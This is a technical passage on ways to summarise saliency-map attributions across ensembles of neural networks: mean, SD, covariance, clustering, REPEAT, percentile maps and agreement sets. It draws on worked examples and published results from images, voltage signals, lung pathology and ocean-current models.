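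They also warn that guided backpropagation's very low overlaps don't show that it is the best method, and they attribute these overlaps to the small number of pixels it highlights. Its insensitivity to the class could also contribute, since contrast maps for different classes would then tend to be similar.

For ensembles, the closest evidence in earlier sections comes from Shaikhina and colleagues, who found that SHAP values vary more when the models' predictions disagree. This finding is about disagreement between models rather than errors, and models can agree on a wrong answer.

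Uncertainty about the prediction is not a good substitute for uncertainty about the map either. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma, 2024) compared the words in saliency maps from five language models, all small by current standards, with the words that human annotators had marked as important. Among correct predictions, the correlation between this match and the model's uncertainty ranged from about −0.38 for some film reviews to 0.57 for hate speech, where the maps matched the annotations better when the models were less certain. The result doesn't support a simple rule that uncertain predictions have bad explanations, although a match with human annotations doesn't prove that a map is faithful.

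### What a direct test would look like

For images, a comparison of features with equal means but different spreads could work like this:

1. Train twenty networks and compute saliency maps with ten of them.
2. Divide each image into patches and add up each network's attributions within every patch.
3. Find pairs of patches in the same image with nearly equal means and very different SDs. Match them on the strength of their edges too, so that outlines do not decide the result.
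4. Fill in one patch of each pair at a time with values from its surroundings, as ROAD does, and record the change in the class score in the ten networks that played no part in the maps.

The average change may well be the same for both patches. In a linear model with exact attributions, it must be, because the mean attribution is the average effect of removing the feature. If features A and B came from such a model, removing either would lower the output by 0.80 on average. But removing A would lower the output by at least 0.4 in all five networks, while removing B would do so in only three.

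The test should therefore record both the average size of the effect and its consistency across the new networks. It should also include at least two explanation methods. If low-spread patches had more consistent effects with integrated gradients but not with guided backpropagation, the low spreads of guided backpropagation would come from the method rather than from agreement among the networks.

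## Which other summaries say more?

For most purposes, the best addition to the mean map is the share of networks in which each feature's attribution exceeds a stated minimum. It shows how consistently a feature matters, and unlike the coefficient of variation (CV), it remains stable when the mean is close to zero. But like the mean and the standard deviation (SD), it describes each pixel separately, which can hide both agreement and disagreement between networks.

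### What pixel-by-pixel summaries leave out

Suppose two neighbouring pixels carry the same information, and their attributions in three networks are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The two attributions add up to 1 in every network, so the networks differ only in how that total is split between the pixels. Yet each pixel has a mean of 0.5, an SD of 0.5 and a CV of 1, which would usually be read as meaning that neither pixel's attribution is reliable.

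To see what the SD map is missing, let d(t,i) be the difference between E(t,i) and mean_i. In network t, the total of features i and j differs from its own mean by d(t,i) + d(t,j). The square of this is:

d(t,i)² + d(t,j)² + 2 × d(t,i) × d(t,j)

Adding up over the networks and dividing by T − 1 gives:

variance of the total = variance_i + variance_j + 2 × covariance_ij

covariance_ij = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ_t d(t,i) × d(t,j)

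The covariance is positive if the two attributions tend to be high in the same networks, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For the two pixels, the products are −0.25, −0.25 and 0, so the covariance is −0.25. The variance of the total is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.

The variance of a larger region's total is the sum of all the pixel variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. The SD map leaves out the covariances, so patches with identical SD maps can have totals that vary by very different amounts. For a patch of 14 by 14 pixels, each with an SD of 0.1, the total has an SD of 1.4 if the pixels vary independently, 19.6 if they all rise and fall together, and 0 if their variations cancel.

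An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, but the SD of the patch totals described earlier reflects all the covariances within a patch, so there is no need to compute each one.

### Covariances and uncertain predictions

Covariances also connect the spread of the attributions to the spread of the predictions. If each network's attributions add up to its output, apart from a constant that all the networks share, then the variance of the prediction is the variance of the total over all features:

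variance of the prediction = Σ_i variance_i + Σ_{i≠j} covariance_ij

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) uses such covariances to explain why a model is uncertain. The method computes ordinary maps with a technique such as layer-wise relevance propagation, then takes the covariances between the attributions. The paper found that second-order effects, which involve single features or products of two features, dominate predictive uncertainty.

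In the four-feature example, B and D have a covariance of 0.62 and a correlation of 0.99. The networks that rely on B also treat D as evidence for the output, while those that ignore B treat D as evidence against it. The combined contribution of B and D has an SD of 1.58, compared with 1.12 if the two were uncorrelated. The SD map shows that both features vary, but not that their variations reinforce each other.

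*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* also starts from the covariance matrix but keeps only its diagonal, which contains the variances. It notes that the variance of an explanation matches an explanation of uncertainty only under specific constraints. The two redundant pixels, for example, would each get a score of 0.25 for their contribution to the uncertainty, although together they add no uncertainty to the prediction.

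One remedy is to score each feature by its variance plus its covariances with all the other features. Both pixels then score 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and the scores of all the features add up to the variance of the prediction. A negative score means that the feature tends to offset variation in the other features.

### Groups of networks with different maps

Suppose eight networks classify a photograph of a dog. Four give the head an attribution of 1 and the legs 0, and the other four do the reverse. Both regions have a mean of 0.5 and an SD of 0.53. No network in the ensemble uses the head and legs equally, but the mean map looks like the map of a network that does.

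In another ensemble, two networks use only the head, two use only the legs, two use both and two use neither. The mean, SD and CV maps are the same as in the first ensemble. The covariance differs (−0.29 in the first ensemble and 0 in the second), but with many regions it is easier to look for groups of similar maps directly.

A common way to find them is k-means clustering:

1. Choose the number of groups and a starting map for the centre of each.
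2. Assign every member to the group with the nearest centre.
3. Replace each centre with the mean map of its group.
4. Repeat the last two steps until no member changes group.

In the four-feature example, the best division of the five networks into two groups puts networks 1, 3 and 5 together, with mean attributions of 1.30 for B and 0.60 for D. Networks 2 and 4 have means of 0.05 for B and −0.85 for D. A has nearly the same mean in both groups. These group means describe the ensemble much better than the overall means of 0.80 for B and 0.02 for D. However, network 5 lies between the groups, and from some starting points k-means would group it with networks 2 and 4.

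Bykov and colleagues clustered the maps from a small dropout network for a picture of trousers. They used SpRAy, a method developed to find typical patterns in the maps of many different images, and got seven groups. They displayed the mean map of each group and suggested treating its share of the ensemble members as the strength of the corresponding prediction strategy.

Such groups may not reflect real divisions among the maps, because k-means returns however many groups a researcher requests. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* used k-means to divide 500 maps of one voltage signal into five groups. All the sampled networks classified the signal correctly. The tightest group concentrated on the true disturbance, and the emphasis moved gradually away from it across the other groups. This gradual shift could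 mean that k-means divided a continuous range. The groups still show what the range contains, including correct predictions whose maps highlight the wrong part of the signal.

Bykov and colleagues became more cautious about what the groups represent. In the 2021 version of their paper, they presented the groups as several prediction strategies that the networks use. In the version published in September 2025, they present them as a way to explore the maps and do not assume that they correspond to separate peaks in the distribution over networks.

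Small ensembles can also miss a group altogether. If a fifth of training runs produce a certain kind of map, about a third of ensembles of five will contain none.

### REPEAT and the question of whether a pixel is certainly important

A pixel's attribution score can be uncertain even when the pixel is almost certainly important. In *REPEAT*, Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024) give the example of two pixels with scores of 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2, where any score above 2 counts as important. An SD map marks the second pixel as much more uncertain, but its 95% interval runs from about 3.2 to 8.0, so it is almost certainly important too. If its scores are normally distributed, only about one in 700 will be below 2.

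REPEAT explains networks that turn an image into a representation, which is a list of numbers that other programs can use, for instance to compare images. There is no class score to explain. REPEAT therefore builds on RELAX, which covers random parts of the image and measures how similar the new representation is to the original one. Pixels score highly if the representation stays similar when they are visible. REPEAT then works like this:

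1. Compute ten RELAX maps of the image, each with new random masks.
2. In each map, count a pixel as important if its score is at least the average score of that map.
3. Estimate the probability p that the pixel is important.
4. Use p(1 − p) as the uncertainty.

The last formula is the variance of a variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It is zero if all the maps agree on whether the pixel is important, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if they are evenly split.

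To compute p, Wickstrøm and colleagues multiply each pass by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in the map, so that they can rank the important pixels. This weighting also affects the uncertainty. A pixel that passes in all ten maps with 60% of the highest score gets p = 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.24, close to the maximum, even though the maps agree that it is important. The original question would be better answered by using the weighted value for the importance map and computing the uncertainty from the unweighted share of maps in which the pixel passes.

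The network stays fixed, so REPEAT measures the sampling error of RELAX. As with RISE, more masks per map would shrink this error, and the uncertainty calculated from the plain share would eventually vanish at nearly every pixel. The researchers reduced the number of masks from 3,000 to about 1,000, partly to save computation and partly to make the maps more varied. Counting how often an attribution passes a threshold also works for retrained networks, but the researchers did not test this.

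### How REPEAT performed

Wickstrøm and colleagues compared REPEAT with RELAX's own variance and with the SDs of three gradient-based methods. They computed these SDs from ten copies of each image with random pixels switched off. The first test randomises the network's weights and measures the relative rise in the complexity (entropy) of the uncertainty map. Entropy is high when the uncertainty is spread evenly over the image. A positive value is good because a random network should have less focused maps.

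The second test uses the total uncertainty of each image to separate satellite images from everyday photographs. The score is the probability that a satellite image has a higher total than a photograph, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the results for photographs from the Pascal VOC image collection, with two networks trained on ImageNet.

| Method | Randomised ResNet50 | Randomised vision transformer | Satellite images, ResNet50 | Satellite images, vision transformer |
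|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, SD | −0.16 | −0.10 | 0.797 | 0.002 |
| Guided backpropagation, SD | −0.23 | −0.10 | 0.782 | 0.001 |
| Integrated gradients, SD | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| RELAX, variance | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| REPEAT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 1.000 | 0.973 |

REPEAT was the only method with a positive result in the first test, and the results on a second set of photographs were similar. In the second test, scores near zero mean that the uncertainty separated the two kinds of image almost perfectly but was lower for the satellite images, possibly because SDs tend to shrink when the attributions are small. The other methods therefore also detected a difference, but REPEAT had the advantage that its uncertainty moved in the expected direction.

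The total uncertainty from REPEAT did not always change in the expected direction either. When the researchers replaced the satellite images with small pictures of clothing, REPEAT scored 0.999 with ResNet50 but 0.001 with the vision transformer. They suggest that REPEAT rated the pictures' black backgrounds as unimportant with high certainty, which lowered the total uncertainty. An image can therefore have a low total because most of it is empty, even if it is unlike the training data.

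REPEAT's uncertainty maps were also more focused than RELAX's, with a complexity of 9.97 on ResNet50 compared with 10.82. The highest possible value for an image of 224 by 224 pixels is 10.82, so RELAX's uncertainty was almost the same everywhere. REPEAT's value corresponds to an even spread over about 43% of the image. Some of this difference comes from REPEAT's thresholding, because any pixel that fails the threshold in all ten maps gets an uncertainty of exactly zero.

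Some evidence suggests that the uncertainty contains information the importance map lacks. REPEAT was tested on a set of small photographs, some of which had been altered to spoil the training of other networks. Its total uncertainty detected the altered images with a score of about 0.85, compared with about 0.6 for its total importance.

### The choice of threshold

The thresholded summaries depend heavily on the threshold. The next table shows the share p of networks in which each feature of the four-feature example passes the threshold, with p(1 − p) in brackets.

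| Threshold | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5/5 (0) | 4/5 (0.16) | 0/5 (0) | 3/5 (0.24) |
| 0.50 | 5/5 (0) | 3/5 (0.24) | 0/5 (0) | 2/5 (0.24) |
| 0.79 | 3/5 (0.24) | 3/5 (0.24) | 0/5 (0) | 1/5 (0.16) |

At a threshold of 0.50, the summary works as intended. A is certainly important, C is certainly unimportant, and the networks disagree about B and D. But at 0.79, A looks exactly as uncertain as B, because A's tightly grouped values lie around the threshold. Anyone who uses this summary should therefore show results for at least two thresholds.

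Using each map's average as the threshold works even less well here. The average in network 1 is 0.83, so A fails with an attribution of 0.80. In network 4 it is −0.02, so B passes with an attribution of zero. B then passes in all five networks and A in only four, which reverses the sensible conclusion. This matters less for REPEAT, where the maps come from one network and have similar averages. For retrained networks, a fixed threshold in the units of the attribution is safer.

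Wickstrøm and colleagues compared four automatic rules for setting the threshold. Three gave similar results. The fourth, Otsu's method, looks for the best division of the scores into two groups, and it produced importance maps that were less stable under small changes. They chose the average because it did slightly better overall. They ran this comparison on the importance maps, so it does not show how much the uncertainty maps depend on the rule.

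### Percentile maps

Bykov and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by displaying percentiles of the attributions at each pixel. Their intersection map shows the 5th percentile, which about 95% of the members exceed. Their union map shows the 95th, so a pixel can be bright even if only a small minority of the members give it a high score. With five members, these are close to the lowest and highest values:

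| Feature | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| D | −0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

B is as bright as A in the mean map, as dark as C in the intersection map and the brightest of all in the union map. The intersection and union maps together show that B matters a great deal in some networks but not in others. D is negative in the intersection map and positive in the union map, so the networks differ in the sign they give it.

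The names "intersection" and "union" fit only positive attributions. If all of B's signs were flipped, its lowest value would be −1.60, and the intersection map would show B as the strongest evidence against the output, even though one network assigns it no attribution. For negative evidence, the high percentile is the conservative choice.

For normally distributed attributions, the 5th and 95th percentiles are the mean minus and plus 1.64 SDs, so percentile maps contain the same information as the mean and SD maps. They add information when the distribution is skewed or has several peaks. A low percentile does not always give a better ranking than the mean. When Mahlau and Nolde combined explanation methods, the lower quartile did slightly worse on insertion than the mean.

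Estimating extreme percentiles requires many ensemble members. The lowest of five values lies, on average, near the 17th percentile of the explanation distribution, so it is a poor estimate of the 5th. With twenty members, the lowest value lies near the 5th percentile on average. Bykov and colleagues found that 100 samples were enough for a stable result.

### Testing the intersection and union maps

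Bykov and colleagues tested these maps by placing handwritten digits on random photographs, so that only the digit was useful for the prediction. They used a small convolutional network and 100 maps for each of 10,000 test images. The first measure, AUC, is the probability that a pixel on the digit ranks above one in the background, with 0.5 being chance. The second is the share of positive attribution that lies on the digit. The map in the last row shows how many members give each pixel more than 5% of the highest attribution in any map.

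| Map | Deep ensemble, AUC | Deep ensemble, share on digit | Dropout, AUC | Dropout, share on digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Intersection | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Union | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Share of positive members | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

The union map covers the digit best but also highlights more of the background. In the intersection map, nearly all the positive attribution is on the digit, though the map leaves much of the digit out. The last map is a reasonable compromise.

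The AUCs of 0.88 and 0.16 are almost symmetric about 0.5, which suggests that they mainly reflect the spread of the attributions. If attributions vary more on the digit than in the background, the digit's pixels will have both the highest 95th percentiles and the lowest 5th percentiles. The mean map's AUC is at chance level, probably because many digit pixels have negative attributions and so rank below an almost neutral background. A ranking by SD might therefore have done well here too, but the paper did not include one.

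With the Laplace approximation, the intersection map had an average share of only 0.78, with an SD of 0.41 between images. We would expect about that SD if the share were 1 for 78% of the images and 0 for the rest. The intersection map may have contained no positive attribution for those other images, so people who use a strict intersection map may sometimes get a blank one.

The second experiment used 22,302 image patches of lung tissue from 200 cancer cases. A dropout network with an accuracy of 87% classified each patch as cancer or not. Bykov and colleagues measured how well the maps located cancer cells that experts had marked. The AUC rose steadily from 0.60 for the 1st percentile to 0.68 for the median and 0.72 for the 99th percentile. The mean map scored 0.66, and a single map with dropout off scored 0.65.

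They propose the intersection map to direct a pathologist to the most certain areas first, and the union map for screening, where missing a small tumour would be worse than checking a harmless area. This division is sensible, but they did not test it with pathologists. They also measured the maps only on patches with cancer, so the results do not show how much healthy tissue a union map would highlight in a patch without cancer.

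A third experiment used networks that recognise horses partly by a photographer's watermark. The watermark stood out even in the intersection map, so almost all the dropout samples relied on it. This agreement makes it unlikely that the highlighting is an accident of one sample, but the watermark is still a misleading cue, like the ruler in the mole photographs.

### One family of summaries

Chen and colleagues treat the mean, variance, CV and percentiles as one family because each is a function of the same explanation distribution. They add the agreement set, which contains every feature whose attribution exceeds δ in at least a fraction η of the ensemble members. With δ = 0.5, the set is {A} for η = 1, {A, B} for η = 0.6 and {A, B, D} for η = 0.4.

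Agreement sets are closely related to percentile maps. Apart from rounding, a feature belongs to the set for η = 0.95 exactly when its 5th percentile exceeds δ. The set therefore resembles an intersection when η is high and a union when η is low. Chen and colleagues define these sets but leave evaluating them to future work.

They tested the other summaries on voltage signals with known disturbances. Their explanation method, occlusion, covers part of the signal and measures the change in the class probability. The table gives averages over the seven types of disturbance that were hard to locate. It shows the overlap with the true location and the share of the total attribution that falls inside that location.

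| Summary | Overlap | Share inside the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Map of a single network | 0.257 | 0.173 |
| Mean of five networks | 0.299 | 0.147 |
| 5th percentile | 0.273 | 0.193 |
| 25th percentile | 0.282 | 0.182 |
| Median | 0.265 | 0.164 |
| 75th percentile | 0.224 | 0.154 |
| 95th percentile | 0.251 | 0.135 |
| Variance | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| CV | 0.142 | 0.163 |

The mean had the best overlap, and its gain of 0.042 over a single network appeared in all five test sets. The 5th percentile had the largest share of attribution inside the disturbance. Chen and colleagues explain that a low percentile keeps the core of a disturbance, where the networks agree, and suppresses the edges, where they disagree. This concentrates the attribution, but the overlap measure always selects a fixed number of time points, so if the edges score too low, it selects points elsewhere.

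No summary was best for every type of event. For spikes, the 95th percentile had an overlap of 0.21 and the mean only 0.12, perhaps because individual networks detect such short events only intermittently. For oscillatory transients, which are brief bursts of rapid oscillation, the 5th percentile did better than the mean (0.64 compared with 0.60). The comparison used only five small networks and artificial signals, so these differences are too uncertain to support a rule about which percentile suits which event.

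### A range for the next network

Ordered values also give a simple way to predict what another network would do. If the members and the new network come from the same random process, the new attribution is equally likely to fall in any of the T + 1 gaps that the existing values leave, including the two at the ends. The chance that it lies between the lowest and the highest value is therefore:

(T − 1)/(T + 1)

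The chance that a new network's attribution falls between the ensemble's lowest and highest values is 67% for five members, 90% for twenty and 95% for thirty-nine, whatever the shape of the distribution. For feature B, there is a 67% chance that a sixth network would give an attribution between 0 and 1.60.

Chen and colleagues checked this by leaving out each of their five networks in turn. The range of the other four should contain the fifth network's attribution 60% of the time, and it did 60.1% of the time. The guarantee applies to each pixel separately, not to a whole map, and only to members from the same source.

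### Medians and signs

A single extreme network can distort both the mean and the SD. If four networks give a feature 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 and a fifth gives it 5.00, the mean is 1.40 and the SD is 2.01. Neither describes any of the five well. The median is 0.50. To measure the spread around it, one can use the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD_i = median over t of |E(t,i) − median_i|

In this example the MAD is 0.02. Multiplying it by 1.48 makes it comparable with the SD for normally distributed values. For such values, the MAD needs about 2.7 times as many members as the SD to be equally precise.

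The median and the MAD can also hide a feature that many of the networks highlight. If 40% of the networks give a feature an attribution of 1 and the rest give it 0, both the median and the MAD are 0. A large gap between the mean and the median is a useful warning of this. The medians also may not add up to a change in the model's output, so a median map generally does not explain the averaged model.

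The simplest statistic is the share of members that agree on the sign. In the four-feature example, A is positive in all five networks and D in three. B and C are both positive in four and zero in the fifth, so the statistic is the same for both, and it works best alongside the mean map. It also needs more than a few members. If signs were random, all five networks would still agree at 6% of pixels, or about 3,100 in a 224 by 224 image. With twenty networks, the expected number is 0.1 pixels.

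### An application to ocean currents

Chen and colleagues cite ocean prediction as a field where distributions of explanations have made a network's results more trustworthy. Oceanographers trained a network to assign each point of the ocean to one of six circulation regimes. The network's weights followed a probability distribution, and its inputs were eight quantities, such as wind, depth, sea level and the Coriolis effect (the deflection of currents by the Earth's rotation). Physical theory predicts which quantities should matter for which currents, so the researchers could compare the explanations with theory rather than human intuition.

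They sampled many networks, applied layer-wise relevance propagation to each, and coloured a point on the map only if the 25th and 75th percentiles of relevance had the same sign, so that at least three-quarters of the samples agreed on whether the quantity helped the prediction. Where the Gulf Stream leaves the continental shelf, wind and the Coriolis effect consistently helped, as theory predicts. In the large wind-driven gyre, wind again helped, but the Coriolis effect consistently counted against the prediction, which contradicts the theory.

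The uncoloured points are harder to interpret because the samples disagreed at some of them, while the quantity had almost no influence at others. Colouring the two cases differently would require a minimum attribution as well as the sign rule.

The oceanographers also computed SHAP values, which agreed more from sample to sample. For the North Atlantic Drift, these showed the Coriolis effect as helpful, as theory predicts, whereas relevance propagation had shown it as strongly unhelpful. This is partly because the SHAP values treat each regime separately. Still, even when samples agree on the sign under one explanation method, another method may give a different sign.

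### Matching the summary to the question

| Question | Suitable statistic | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| What does the averaged model respond to? | Signed mean | Opposite effects cancel |
| How strongly does a typical network respond? | Mean absolute value | Noise raises it |
| How much does one attribution vary between networks? | SD | Usually larger for large attributions |
| How large is that variation relative to the mean? | CV | Unusable for means near zero |
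| How much does a region's contribution vary? | SD of the region's total | Choose the regions in advance |
| Which features make the predictions differ? | Each feature's variance plus its covariances | Attributions must add up to the output |
| Do the networks fall into groups? | Mean map and size of each cluster | Clustering always returns groups |
| How often does a feature matter? | Share of members above a minimum | Depends on the minimum |
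| Which features raise the output in nearly every network? | 5th percentile | Needs at least about twenty members |
| Which features raise the output in at least a few networks? | 95th percentile | Also highlights noise |
| What is typical if a few networks are extreme? | Median and MAD | Can hide a large minority |
| Does a feature raise or lower the output? | Share of members with each sign | Ignores the size of the effect |
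| Where will the next network's attribution fall? | Range from lowest to highest | Covers only 67% with five members |
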